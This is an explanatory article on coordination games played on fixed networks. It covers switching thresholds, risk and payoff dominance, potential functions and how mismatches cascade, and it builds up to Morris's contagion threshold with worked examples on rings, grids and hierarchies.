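# Coordination games on fixed networks and how miscoordination spreads from neighbour to neighbour

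## Coordination games, networks and mismatched links

In a coordination game, people gain by making the same choice as those they deal with. Examples include choosing which side of the road to drive on, which language to speak or which messaging service to use. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have studied what happens when each player deals with only a few neighbours in a network and one player departs from the common choice. That player's neighbours no longer match it, and some of them may gain by switching too, which creates mismatches with their own neighbours. Whether the disturbance dies out or spreads through the whole network depends on the payoffs and the pattern of links.

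### Players, links and payoffs

The players are the nodes of a network. A link joins two players who deal with each other, which makes them neighbours, and a player's degree is its number of neighbours. In *Games on Networks*, a survey of the field, Jackson and Zenou (2012) model a player's payoff as depending only on its own action and those of its neighbours. Players further away affect that payoff only through chains of neighbours.

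*Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) places a copy of a two-player game on every link of a network. Each player chooses one action, plays it against all neighbours at once, and receives the sum of the payoffs.

In an office where people exchange documents, each employee saves files in either an old format (action 0) or a new one (action 1), and two colleagues can open each other's files only if they use the same format. Each employee cares only about matching the people she works with directly. *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2010), uses payoffs that suit this case, with 3 for matching on the new action, 2 for matching on the old one and 0 for a mismatch. The table gives the employee's payoff from one link, and the colleague's payoffs mirror it.

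| | Colleague uses old format (0) | Colleague uses new format (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee uses old format (0) | 2 | 0 |
| Employee uses new format (1) | 0 | 3 |

A link whose two ends play different actions is a mismatched link, and miscoordination means the presence of such links.

### The switching threshold

Suppose an employee has seven colleagues and three of them have moved to the new format. If she stays with the old one, she matches four people and earns 8. If she moves, she matches three and earns 9, so she should move even though most of her colleagues have not. Had only two moved, she would earn 10 by staying and 6 by moving. Moving therefore becomes the better choice when the share of her colleagues who have moved passes a threshold between two sevenths and three sevenths. This threshold can be calculated for any payoffs with a little algebra.

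Write u(a, a′) for what a player gets from one link when it plays a and the neighbour plays a′. The game is a coordination game if matching is the better reply to either action, that is, if u(0,0) > u(1,0) and u(1,1) > u(0,1). Now let a player have d neighbours, a share p of whom play action 1. Its total payoffs are

from action 1: d × [p·u(1,1) + (1 − p)·u(1,0)]

from action 0: d × [p·u(0,1) + (1 − p)·u(0,0)]

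Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of action 1:

d × [p·(u(1,1) − u(0,1)) − (1 − p)·(u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

Write c₁ for u(1,1) − u(0,1), which is what a player loses by failing to match a neighbour on action 1, and c₀ for u(0,0) − u(1,0), which is what it loses by failing to match a neighbour on action 0. The advantage is zero or more exactly when p is at least

q = c₀ / (c₀ + c₁)

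This q is the switching threshold. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000), which most later economic work on the subject follows, has the same formula. For the office, q is 2/(2 + 3), or two fifths.

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what its neighbours are playing. In this game the best response is action 1 when at least a share q of the neighbours play 1, and action 0 otherwise.

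The threshold does not depend on the degree d, so players with few links and players with many need the same share of their neighbours to move before they do. At q = 2/5, an employee with two colleagues moves once one of them has moved, while an employee with 200 waits for 80. The threshold is a share because payoffs are added up link by link. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, distinguish a smaller branch of the literature in which a player instead needs a fixed number of neighbours, however many it has.

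### One number for every such game

The advantage of action 1 can also be written as d × S × (p − q), where S is the sum of the two losses from failing to match. A larger S raises the stakes without ever changing which action is better. It follows that any two coordination games with the same q have the same best responses on every network, and Morris replaces them all with the simplest one:

| | Neighbour plays 0 | Neighbour plays 1 |
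|---|---|---|
| Player plays 0 | q | 0 |
| Player plays 1 | 0 | 1 − q |

We can convert any coordination game to this form if we subtract u(1,0) from both payoffs in the first column and u(0,1) from both in the second, then divide all the payoffs by S. The subtraction doesn't change how a player's two actions compare, because the player cannot choose the column. In the office game, the payoffs become 2/5 for matching on the old format and 3/5 for matching on the new.

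The procedure also works when a mismatch causes a loss. *Interaction Games* (Morris, 1997) describes an investment game in which investing costs 2 and returns 3 if the other player also invests. Each player gets 1 if both invest, a lone investor loses 2, and a player who stays out gets 0. Staying out when the other player invests therefore forgoes 1, so q is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

Papers use different payoff tables for the same game. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) gives action 0 a payoff of zero whatever the neighbour does, and action 1 a payoff of 1 − θ if the neighbour also plays 1 and −θ if it does not, so the "task difficulty" θ is the switching threshold. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) uses the normalised table and traces the model to Morris and to the economist Lawrence Blume's work of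 the 1990s.

### Two ways for an action to be the better one

An equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises) is a state in which no player could gain by changing only its own action. In a coordination game on a network, everyone playing 0 and everyone playing 1 are both equilibria. Researchers compare these two equilibria in two ways, which can rank them differently.

The payoff-dominant action gives everyone the highest payoff if all play it. The risk-dominant action gives the higher expected payoff against a neighbour who is equally likely to play either action. Against such a neighbour, a player can treat p as one half, so action 1 is risk-dominant when q is below one half and action 0 is risk-dominant when q is above it. Jackson and Zenou credit the term "risk-dominant" to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

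In the office example, the new format is better by both criteria. The stag hunt is the standard case where the two criteria favour different choices. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes the story from Rousseau's *A Discourse on Inequality*, in which a group can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but a man who sees a hare within reach will go after it. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) gives a general form of the game, in which one action yields a fixed payoff whatever the others do, and the other yields a payoff that rises with the number of players who choose it.

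In an invented example of this conflict, hunting hare (action 0) is worth 3 whatever the neighbour does, while hunting stag (action 1) is worth 4 if the neighbour also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. If everyone hunts stag, each player gets 4 per link, the best possible result. But against a neighbour who is equally likely to do either, hunting stag is worth 2 on average and hunting hare is worth 3. The threshold for hunting stag is 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, so a player with four neighbours needs three of them to hunt stag before joining. A mismatched link here hurts only the stag hunter, since the hare hunter gets 3 either way.

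The normalisation preserves best responses but not welfare comparisons. In the normalised stag hunt, matching on hare gives each player 3/4 and matching on stag gives 1/4, so everyone appears to be better off hunting hare. The risk-dominant action is always payoff-dominant in the normalised game, so any conflict between the two can be seen only in the original payoffs.

When q is one half, neither action is risk-dominant and the game is one of pure coordination. Each player wants to choose the same action as the majority of its neighbours. Jackson and Zenou call this the majority game. The usual example is keeping to the left or the right of the road.

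| Game | Both play 0 | Both play 1 | Playing 0 against 1 | Playing 1 against 0 | q | Risk-dominant | Payoff-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File formats | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Side of the road | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | neither | neither |

### Mismatched links when everyone is doing their best

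An equilibrium can contain mismatched links. Neary analyses a network of six players whose payoffs are the same as those in the office example, apart from scale. One employee, at the centre, works with three others. Two of those three each have one further colleague, and the third has none. This network has four equilibria. In one, everyone uses the old format, and in another, everyone uses the new one. In each of the other two, one of the employees with a further colleague uses the new format, as does that colleague, while the remaining four people use the old.

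The link between such a pair and the centre is mismatched, so neither end earns anything from it. The member of the pair who works with the centre earns 3 from her partner and would earn only 2 by going back to the old format. The employee at the centre earns 4 from his two colleagues on the old format and would earn only 3 by moving to the new one. Each would like the other to switch, but neither gains by switching.

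Nor does a switch that benefits the player who makes it have to reduce the number of mismatched links. Wang and colleagues proved that a game of this kind always has a potential function, a single number for the whole network which changes, whenever one player switches, by exactly the change in that player's payoff. In normalised payoffs, and leaving out a constant, it is

(½ − q) × (total degree of the players on action 1) − ½ × (number of mismatched links)

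In pure coordination the first term is zero, so every switch that raises a player's payoff also lowers the number of mismatched links. This is not guaranteed when q differs from ½. The employee with seven colleagues was better off after she moved to the new format, even though her mismatched links rose from three to four. Only a switch to the risk-dominant action can raise a player's payoff while adding mismatched links, because a switch to the other action raises her payoff only when more than half of her neighbours already play it.

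### The standard assumptions

The basic model, in the form Morris gave it and with small variations elsewhere, rests on the following.

1. Links are fixed. Nobody drops a neighbour or finds a new one during play.
2. Links are mutual, and no player is its own neighbour. Morris calls mutuality a substantive assumption: if one player cares about another's action, the other must care about the first's.
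3. Each player has a limited number of neighbours, and some path of links connects any two players. Morris also assumes an infinite population, for convenience. Jackson and Zenou present a version for finite networks.
4. All players have the same payoffs and every link counts equally, so one q holds for everyone.
5. Players react to present play. A player who revises its action picks the best response to what its neighbours are doing, with no attempt to forecast what they will do next. Easley and Kleinberg describe this as a myopic model of decision-making.
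6. Some rule settles ties.
7. Each player uses one action against all its neighbours.

Ties usually matter little, because they arise only when q exactly equals a share that some player's neighbours can make up. For example, an employee with five colleagues, two of them on the new format, earns 6 either way. Morris and the textbook both have such a player choose action 1, whereas in *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) an indifferent player keeps its current action. Ties are more of a problem in pure coordination, where any player with two neighbours, one playing each action, is indifferent.

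Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions, for instance by letting players use both actions at once, move at the same time or change neighbours. The most important assumption is that players "cannot tailor their behaviour for each neighbour", as Morris puts it. This suits a choice that a person makes once for everybody, such as the mobile phone plan in an example by Davis and colleagues, but it fits bilingual speakers poorly because they can use different languages with different neighbours.

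Suppose three employees are in a line, with Ben working with both Ana and Carla, who do not work with each other. All three use the old format until Ana switches to the new one. If Ben can save a copy in each format with no extra effort, he sends Ana the new one and Carla the old one. Carla can still open everything she could open before, so she has no reason to switch. When players can tailor their choice to each neighbour like this, each link is a separate two-player game, and what happens on one link does not affect the others.

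If Ben must use a single format, Ana's switch also affects Carla, who has never exchanged a file with Ana. Before the switch, Ben earned 2 from each colleague. Now he earns 2 in total if he keeps his format and 3 if he follows Ana, so he follows her. His format then matches Ana's but no longer matches Carla's.

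## How one mismatch leads to the next

Ben's switch leaves Carla with a mismatch that she did nothing to cause. Suppose the line continues past her to a fourth employee, Dan, who still uses the old format. Before Ben switched, Carla earned 2 from each of her two colleagues. Now she earns only the 2 from Dan. She would earn 3 by switching too, so she does, and then Dan cannot open her files.

When a player switches from action 0 to action 1, its links to neighbours still on 0 become mismatched. Each of those neighbours then compares what its two actions would now earn. If the share of its neighbours on action 1 has reached q, it switches too, which mismatches its own links to players still on 0, and the process repeats. If the share is below q, it stays on 0 despite the mismatch, at least until another neighbour switches.

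When a neighbour switches, the gap between the payoffs of a player's two actions changes, and this gap determines whether she switches too. In the office, each colleague who moves takes 2 off the value of staying and adds 3 to the value of moving. The employee with seven colleagues is worse off when two of them move, but she keeps the old format because its payoff is still higher. A player can also switch without first losing anything. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter's payoff stays the same when a neighbour goes after the stag, but the hunter is now one neighbour closer to joining.

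### A ring of eight players

Eight employees, A to H, form a ring in which each works only with the two on either side. The payoffs are the same as in the office example, so q is 0.4. One neighbour on the new format is enough to make an employee switch, because one is half of their neighbours. Everyone starts on the old format. Then A and B both move to the new one, and after that all the employees revise their choices at the same time, once per round.

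| Round | On the new format | Number | Mismatched links | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | nobody | 0 | none | 32 |
| 0 | A, B | 2 | B–C, H–A | 26 |
| 1 | A, B, C, H | 4 | C–D, G–H | 30 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, G, H | 6 | D–E, F–G | 34 |
| 3 | everyone | 8 | none | 48 |

A and B lose at first, each earning 3 instead of 4. But neither gains by switching back alone, because it would lose 3 from the other and gain only 2 from the neighbour on its far side. C's payoff falls from 4 to 2 when B switches, then rises to 3 when C follows and to 6 once D switches too.

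The number of players using the new format grows, and nobody who adopts it abandons it. But there are never more than two mismatches, and each one stays on a link for one round before moving to the next link out. When the mismatches reach the links on either side of E and F, those two players switch together and the mismatches disappear.

Morris describes the same process on an endless line, where the two mismatched links move apart for ever, and credits the argument to the economist Glenn Ellison. On a ring the links must eventually meet, because the player on the old-format side of a mismatched link always gains by switching. In *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) give the corresponding result for a finite line, where the only equilibria are the two in which everybody plays the same action, unless the threshold is exactly one half. If q had been above one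 half, C and H would have stayed put and A and B would each have switched back, ending the disturbance in one round.

### When each switch creates several mismatches

Mismatches can multiply in a tree. Morris's example is a hierarchy in which each player has the same number of subordinates and everyone except the player at the top has one superior. With two subordinates each, a player in the middle has three neighbours. If only its superior moves to the new format, one third of its neighbours have moved, which is below the required 0.4. Staying earns 4 and moving earns 3, so the office cascade that spread around the whole ring does not spread here.

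If the payoff for matching on the new format rises from 3 to 5, q falls to 2/7. Moving now earns the subordinate 5, so it switches. In a four-level hierarchy of 15 players where the top player moves and never goes back, the number of players on the new format goes from 1 to 3, 7 and then 15, while the number of mismatched links goes from 2 to 4, 8 and then 0. When a player in the middle switches, it removes the mismatch with its superior and creates two with its subordinates. The players at the bottom have no subordinates, so their switches create no new mismatches.

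### Counting the mismatched links

The same formula applies to the ring and the tree. Suppose a player on action 0 has n1 neighbours on action 1 and n0 neighbours on action 0. If the player switches to action 1, its n1 mismatched links become matched and its n0 matched links become mismatched, so the number of mismatched links in the network changes by n0 − n1. The number stays the same when C switches in the ring, where n0 and n1 are both 1, and rises by one when a player in the middle of the tree switches, where n0 is 2 and n1 is 1.

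At q = ½, every switch that raises a player's payoff, in either direction, removes at least one mismatched link. If the seed has L links to players outside it, the cascade starts with L mismatched links, so at most L further switches can follow if players move one at a time. If every player has an even number of neighbours, n1 − n0 is also even, so each switch removes at least two mismatched links and at most L/2 switches can follow.

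A cascade can reach the limit of L. Suppose X and Y, the seed, have switched permanently. T works with X, Y and U. U works with T, X and V. V works with U, Y and W, and W works only with V. Four links therefore connect the seed to the rest of the network. T switches first, followed by U and then V, each because two of its three colleagues have switched. W switches last because its only colleague, V, has switched. Each switch reduces the number of mismatched links by one, from 4 to 0.

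The limit does not cover switches by indifferent players. Durand, Como and Fagnani (2019), in *Controlling network coordination games*, study the majority game in which an indifferent player chooses at random. They point out that if no player has more than two neighbours, forcing one player to stay on action 1 is enough to convert every player connected to it by a path. On a ring at q = ½, a player with one neighbour on each action swaps one mismatch for another by switching, so mismatches can move around the ring until they meet, without lowering the payoff of any player who switches.

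In *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs*, McAlister (2026) considers the case q = ½ on planar networks, which can be drawn flat without links crossing. He describes miscoordination using a border that separates the players on 0 from the players on 1 and crosses each mismatched link once. A player gains by switching if the border crosses more than half of its links. After the switch, the border passes round the player's other side and is shorter, because it crosses fewer links. McAlister compares the border to a rubber band stretched round a polyhedron. If the band eventually slides off wherever it is placed, the network has no equilibrium in which both actions survive. He warns that the comparison is strictly accurate only in the limit where the network becomes a smooth surface.

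When q is below one half, the limit on the number of switches no longer holds. A player switches to action 1 once at least a fraction q of its neighbours play it, so a switch can replace each old mismatch with as many as (1 − q)/q new ones. That ratio is 1.5 at q = 0.4, which is too low for a hierarchy where each switch has to replace one mismatch with two. At q = 2/7 it is 2.5, which is enough. When q is above one half, the ratio is below 1, and each switch to action 1 removes more mismatches than it creates. Morris counts mismatches this way to prove that the contagion threshold, the largest q at which some finite seed can convert an entire infinite network, is at most one half.

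The simple count also works at other values of q if we add neighbours who never change their action. *Network games with heterogeneous players* proves that any such game has the same best responses as a majority game with some of these extra neighbours. In the ring of eight, each player needs only one, permanently on the new format. A player then follows the majority of its three neighbours, so it switches once one real neighbour is on the new format. After A and B have moved, there are two mismatched links in the ring and six more to the extra neighbours. If C moves next, it resolves its mismatches with B and with its extra neighbour and creates one with D, so the total falls from eight to seven. The advantage of the new format is therefore represented by mismatches with the extra neighbours, which are there from the beginning and are resolved as the cascade spreads.

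### A number that rises with every switch

The potential function does this accounting for any q without extra players. To get it, add up the normalised payoffs for matching over all the links:

potential = q × (links with both ends on 0) + (1 − q) × (links with both ends on 1)

When a player switches from 0 to 1, n0 links leave the first group and n1 links join the second. The potential changes by (1 − q)·n1 − q·n0, which equals the change in the player's own payoff. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) states the general principle that a network's potential is the sum of its links' potentials. The expression differs from Wang and colleagues' only by a constant, q times the number of links.

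The process must stop on a finite network if players move one at a time and switch only when they gain. Every switch raises the potential, so the network can never return to a state it has left, and with n players there are only 2ⁿ states. The last state must be an equilibrium, because otherwise some player would still gain by switching.

The argument also shows how long the process can take. With the original office payoffs, a matched link counts 2 on the old format and 3 on the new. The potential is then a whole number no larger than three times the number of links, and each switch adds at least 1, so the total number of switches is at most three times the number of links. In the ring, the potential starts at 16, and the deviation by A and B lowers it to 13. If C, H, D, G, E and F then switch in that order, it rises to 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 and finally 24. The last switch adds 6 because it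 resolves a mismatch on both sides of F.

A cascade can stop before the potential reaches its overall maximum, leaving some links mismatched. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that the equilibria are the local maxima of the potential, the states from which no single switch raises it. Wang and colleagues proved that on a connected network, all players take the same action at the overall maximum.

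### Forced deviators and one-off errors

A and B needed no outside support, because each had a reason to stay once the other had moved. A player who deviates alone has no such reason. If only A moves to the new format, A earns nothing and would earn 4 by going back.

If A is a forced deviator, who can never go back, B and H each have one neighbour on the new format, so they switch when their turns come, and the rest of the ring follows. If A has made a one-off error and can correct it, the result depends on who revises first. Suppose players revise one at a time in random order. If A revises before B and H, A goes back and no one else switches. If B or H revises first, that player joins A on the new format, and neither of them then wants to leave it. Each of the three is equally likely to be first, so the error dies out with probability one third and spreads to the whole ring with probability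 two thirds.

If q were 0.6, B and H would not follow A, whether A deviated by mistake or was forced to. A mistake would last only until A revised its choice, but a forced deviation would leave A's links to B and H permanently mismatched.

Many models of cascades assume that nobody who has switched can switch back. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, object that people change their opinions back and forth and that failed systems recover. Morris found that the assumption doesn't affect whether some finite seed can take over an infinite network. Some seeds succeed only when switching back is impossible, but then another finite seed, possibly a larger one, succeeds without the restriction. On a line with q below one half, for example, one deviator is enough if it cannot switch back, but two are needed if they can.

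### Moving one at a time or all at once

The process is guaranteed to stop only if players take turns. *Local Certification of Majority Dynamics* (Maldonado, Montealegre and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest example of it not stopping, in which two linked players start on different actions. If only one revises, they match, but if both revise at once, they swap actions and keep swapping forever. Morris describes the same thing on a line where odd-numbered players start on action 1 and even-numbered players on action 0. Every player's neighbours are on the opposite action, so everyone switches in every round.

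A single error can produce this pattern. In the ring of eight with q = 0.4, suppose A switches to the new format by mistake and all players then revise at the same time each round. In the first round, B and H switch to the new format while A switches back. After the second round, A, C and G use the new format, and after the third, B, D, F and H do. From then on, the new format alternates between A, C, E, G and B, D, F, H. All eight links stay mismatched for ever, although the new format is risk-dominant and better for everyone. On a ring of nine players, the same error converts everybody after eight rounds. Adam and colleagues prove that a ring with an odd number of players has no such alternation when one neighbour is enough to make a player switch.

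When all players on any finite network best-respond simultaneously, each one eventually either settles on one action or switches every round. *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (2016) credits this theorem to Goles and Olivos and, independently, to Poljak and Sůra.

Adam and colleagues prove it by turning simultaneous moves into moves in turn. They make two copies of every player, one for its action in even rounds and one for its action in odd rounds. Wherever two players share a link, they link the even copy of each to the odd copy of the other. Each round updates only one set of copies. Copies in the same set are not linked, so moving together has the same result as moving in turn, and the potential argument applies. Once the doubled network stops changing, each player has one fixed action for even rounds and one for odd rounds. If the two are the same, the player has settled, and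 otherwise it alternates. They show that the doubled network stops changing after at most a number of rounds proportional to the square of the number of players. Maldonado and colleagues report that in the majority game, the number of links is also an upper limit on the number of rounds.

The order of moves matters for fragile seeds such as A alone, but not for all seeds. If A and B both start on the new format, no player who has switched ever gains by switching back, so the whole ring ends up on the new format whether players move together or in turn. For infinite networks, Morris shows that when q is below the contagion threshold, some finite seed succeeds under any order, provided players switch only to best responses and keep getting chances to revise.

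### Diseases and information cascades

On the ring, the new format spreads much like an infection because each player has only two neighbours, so one neighbour using it is enough to make the player switch. A disease can pass from one infected contact however many healthy contacts a person has, but in a coordination game, neighbours on the old action count against the change, so an employee with many colleagues is harder to convert than one with few.

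Extra links can therefore have opposite effects on a disease and on the new format. Suppose C and G in the ring of eight start working together. Their link gives a disease that starts with A and B a short cut, but it blocks the new format. C now has three colleagues, and only one of them has moved, which is below the threshold of 0.4. C earns 4 by staying and 3 by moving, so it stays. H still switches, but G then faces the same choice as C and also stays. The cascade stops with three players on the new format and two mismatched links that last indefinitely. Without the extra link, everyone would have switched.

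In an information cascade, people copy others because the others may know something. A traveller who sees a crowd at one of two restaurants may infer that the food is better there. Her meal would be just as good if the crowd left, and if she learned that the first customers had picked at random, she would have no reason to copy them. Carla, by contrast, follows Ben because she needs to open his files, and she would follow him even if she knew that it all started when Ana pressed the wrong key. Real decisions can involve both motives. A survey chapter on *threshold models of social influence* (2009) notes that people join collective action partly to affiliate with a cause and partly because they infer from others' participation that it is likely to succeed.

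### Better and worse conventions

Because players respond to their own payoffs, a cascade can leave everybody worse off, though in the file-format ring the total payoff rose from 32 to 48. Suppose the same eight players now all start by hunting stag (action 0) and can switch to hare (action 1). With the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt (4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare regardless of what the other player does), the threshold for switching to hare is one quarter.

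If A and B switch from stag to hare, C still hunts stag with D and earns 4. C would earn 6 from hare, so C switches too, as does H on the other side. The cascade runs through the same three rounds as before. The total payoff falls from 64 to 52 when A and B switch, then to 48 and 44 in the first two rounds, before returning to 48 in the third and staying there. Each player ends up earning 6, down from 8 when everyone hunted stag.

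C's switch raises its own payoff by 2 and lowers D's by 4. The potential includes only the first effect, so it rises throughout the cascade while the players' total payoff falls. Two adjacent players cannot reverse the loss by returning to stag. The threshold for stag is three quarters, so their neighbours would not follow, and each of the two would earn only 4, all of it from the other, instead of the 6 they would earn from hare.

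## When a few deviators can convert a whole network

On the ring of eight, two adjacent deviators convert everyone if q is below one half and nobody if it is above. Other networks have different cutoffs. Morris showed how to find the cutoff for any network, which is called the contagion threshold ξ.

### A small seed in an endless network

"A few deviators" is hard to define on a finite network. Two players are a quarter of the ring of eight, and a seed that includes everybody succeeds at any q. Morris therefore assumes an infinite population in which each player has at most M neighbours, for some fixed M. Any finite seed is then a negligible fraction of the network.

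He describes the state of play by the set X of players on action 1. The best-response operator, Π, turns this set into the set of players for whom action 1 is the best response to it:

Π(X) = all players with at least a share q of their neighbours in X

If everyone revises at once, the players in Π(X) play action 1 after one round, those in Π(Π(X)) after two, and so on. On an endless line of players numbered …, −1, 0, 1, 2, … with q at or below one half, the seed {0, 1} becomes {−1, 0, 1, 2}, then {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3}, and eventually reaches every player. The seed {0} becomes {−1, 1} and then {−2, 0, 2}, so action 1 spreads outwards, but each player it reaches keeps switching between the two actions. With q above one half, either seed disappears after one round.

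The contagion threshold ξ is the largest q at which some finite seed converts the whole population in this way, and such a seed also exists at every smaller q. The payoffs determine q, and the network's links determine ξ. Easley and Kleinberg call the same number the cascade capacity, although the seed players in their version never reconsider their choice.

### Why it does not matter whether deviators can go back

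Morris proved that ξ is the same whether or not players can switch back. If they cannot, each round changes the set of players on action 1 from X to X together with Π(X), so the set can only grow. Any seed that succeeds when players can switch back therefore also succeeds when they cannot. The converse is harder to prove and requires a larger seed.

Suppose X is a finite seed that converts everyone when nobody can switch back. After some number of rounds, all the neighbours of X have switched to action 1. Let Z be the set of all players on action 1 at that point, and suppose the process restarts with Z as the seed and everyone free to switch back. Nobody in Z gains by switching back, because the members of X have all their neighbours in Z, and every other member switched when at least a share q of its neighbours were already playing action 1. The players in Z therefore stay on action 1, and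 it spreads to everyone else as it did before.

On a square grid where each player has four neighbours and q is one quarter, a lone deviator who is free to switch back does so in the same round that its four neighbours switch to action 1. If the deviator is forced to stay, a cross of five players is on action 1 after one round. If that cross is the seed, none of its players need forcing, because the middle player has four neighbours on action 1 and each of the others has one, which is enough.

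### Thresholds of particular networks

If q is at most 1/M, a single neighbour on action 1 is enough to convert any player. One forced deviator therefore converts the whole network, so ξ is at least 1/M. We can find an upper limit on ξ by looking for a group of players beyond the seed in which nobody has enough neighbours outside the group to be the first to switch, because then nobody in it ever switches. Morris calls such a group cohesive and proved that only cohesive groups can stop a cascade.

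On the line, a player next to the seed has one of its two neighbours in it, so ξ is 1/2.

On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, any finite seed fits inside a rectangle, and a player outside the rectangle has at most one neighbour inside. If q is above 1/4, nobody outside ever switches, so ξ is 1/4. In m dimensions each player has 2m neighbours and the same argument gives 1/(2m), or 1/6 in three dimensions. Morris warns that it would be premature to conclude from this that contagion becomes impossible as the network becomes richer.

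If players on the square grid also interact with their diagonal neighbours, each has eight neighbours. A player beside a flat edge of the rectangle now has three neighbours inside, and no outsider has more, so ξ rises to 3/8. Easley and Kleinberg work through the case of q = 3/8 with a three-by-three block of players as the seed. The player opposite the middle of each side switches first, because it touches three members of the block. The players on either side of each of these four switch next, because they now have three neighbours on action 1. The players diagonally opposite the corners start with only one neighbour on action 1 and switch in the third round, along with another player beyond the middle of each side. The number of players on action 1 goes from 9 to 13, 21 and 29, and keeps growing without limit.

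The threshold rises further when players deal with others who are further away. If each player's neighbours are all those within n steps in every direction, diagonals included, a player beside a flat edge has n rows of 2n + 1 neighbours on the other side of it. In m dimensions, this gives

ξ = n(2n + 1)^(m−1) / [(2n + 1)^m − 1]

On the square grid, ξ is 5/12 for n = 2 and 7/16 for n = 3, and it approaches one half as n grows. With n = 1, ξ falls from 3/8 in two dimensions to 9/26 in three, and it keeps falling with each further dimension, but never below one third. If diagonal neighbours are excluded, ξ falls towards zero as dimensions are added.

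Morris also gives examples that are not grids. In one, the population is divided into a line of regions, each with m players who all deal with each other. Each player also deals with one player in each adjacent region, and so has m + 1 neighbours. Even when a whole region has switched, a player in the next one has only one neighbour there, so ξ is 1/(m + 1). An earlier version of Morris's paper has families of four, in which each person deals with the other three and one outsider. At any q above one quarter, a family playing action 0 keeps playing it whatever the rest of the population does.

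In an endless hierarchy where everyone has m subordinates, whole branches always lie below the seed. The player at the head of such a branch has only one neighbour outside it, its superior, so ξ is again 1/(m + 1). With two subordinates ξ is one third, so the office cascade failed in the hierarchy at q = 0.4, which is above ξ, and succeeded at q = 2/7, which is below it.

In the office example, matching on the old format has a payoff of 2. The last column gives the minimum payoff for matching on the new format that allows some finite seed to convert everyone.

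| Network | Neighbours | ξ | Lowest payoff for the new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Square grid, within two steps | 24 | 5/12 | 2.8 |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | 3.33 |
| Hierarchy, two subordinates | 3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Square grid, no diagonals | 4 | 1/4 | 6 |
| Regions of three | 4 | 1/4 | 6 |
| Three-dimensional grid, no diagonals | 6 | 1/6 | 10 |

The new format, at its original value of 3, can take over only the first two networks. On the others, everyone would be better off with it, but no finite group can start the change. For this reason, Easley and Kleinberg describe the grid with diagonals as a kind of failure of social optimality.

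### Putting the players in order

Morris also shows how to find ξ without following a cascade round by round. If the players are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on in any order, some share of each player's neighbours will have lower numbers than that player. The contagion threshold ξ is the largest p for which some numbering makes this share at least p for every player beyond a certain point.

To see why, suppose such a numbering exists and every player after number K has at least a share p of its neighbours earlier in the order. If the first K players are forced to deviate and q equals p, player K + 1 has enough neighbours on action 1 to switch. Player K + 2 can then switch too, and so on through the whole population, so ξ is at least p. Conversely, suppose a finite seed converts everyone at some q when nobody can switch back. Number the seed players first and then everyone else in the order they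 switch. Each player outside the seed switched when at least a share q of its neighbours were already playing action 1, so this numbering is of the required kind.

One good numbering is therefore enough to give a lower bound on ξ. On the line, the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … gives every player after the first exactly one earlier neighbour out of two. For the grid with diagonals, Morris numbers the players by their straight-line distance from a central point. A line through any player, perpendicular to the direction of the centre, passes through at most two of the player's eight neighbours, and at least three of the others are closer to the centre than the player is. This gives a lower bound of 3/8 without the need to track how the corners fill in.

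### Why the threshold never exceeds one half

The numbering leads to a short proof that ξ is at most one half on every network, which Morris credits to a suggestion by David McAdams. Let h(k) be the number of links between the first k players and everybody after them. Adding the next player to the first group changes this number as follows:

h(k + 1) = h(k) − (links from player k + 1 to earlier players) + (links from player k + 1 to later players)

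Suppose ξ were above one half. Then for some numbering, every player after number K would have more than half of its neighbours earlier in the order. Its links to earlier players would outnumber its links to later ones, so h would fall by at least one with each player added. But h(K) is at most M × K, because each of the first K players has at most M links. After more than M × K further players, h would be negative, which is impossible for a number of links.

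Easley and Kleinberg prove the same limit by counting mismatched links round by round, as does Procaccia (2026) in the lecture slides *Cascade Models*.

The argument also limits how far a cascade can go when q is above one half. A seed of K players has at most M × K links to outsiders, and each switch reduces the number of links between players on action 1 and the rest by at least one, so the number of players on action 1 can never exceed (M + 1) × K. If nobody has more than eight neighbours, ten deviators can never bring the total above 90.

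An action can therefore spread from a finite seed to a whole infinite network only if it is risk-dominant. The exception is q = 1/2, where the cascade continues because indifferent players on the line choose action 1. Risk dominance does not guarantee that an action will spread. At q = 0.4, the new format is risk-dominant on every network in the table but can spread through only two of them.

Easley and Kleinberg conclude that a worse technology cannot displace a better one already in widespread use. This is true for their payoffs because a mismatch earns nothing, so the risk-dominant action is also the one that pays most when everyone uses it. In the stag hunt, the same result keeps the worse convention in place. Stag has a threshold of three quarters, so no finite group of stag hunters can convert a population of hare hunters on any network of this kind. Hare has a threshold of one quarter,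 and a finite group of hare hunters can convert a population of stag hunters on every network in the table except the three-dimensional grid.

### What brings the threshold close to one half

Morris identifies two properties that together bring ξ close to its maximum.

The first is low neighbour growth, which depends on how many players are within n steps of a given player. Counting the player itself, there are 2n + 1 on the line and 2n² + 2n + 1 on the square grid without diagonals. From the top of a hierarchy where everyone has two subordinates, there are 2^(n+1) − 1. At twenty steps, these are 41, 841 and 2,097,151. A network has low neighbour growth if the number grows more slowly than any exponential, meaning that the number divided by γⁿ shrinks to zero for every γ above 1. The line and the grid have this property, but the hierarchy does not.

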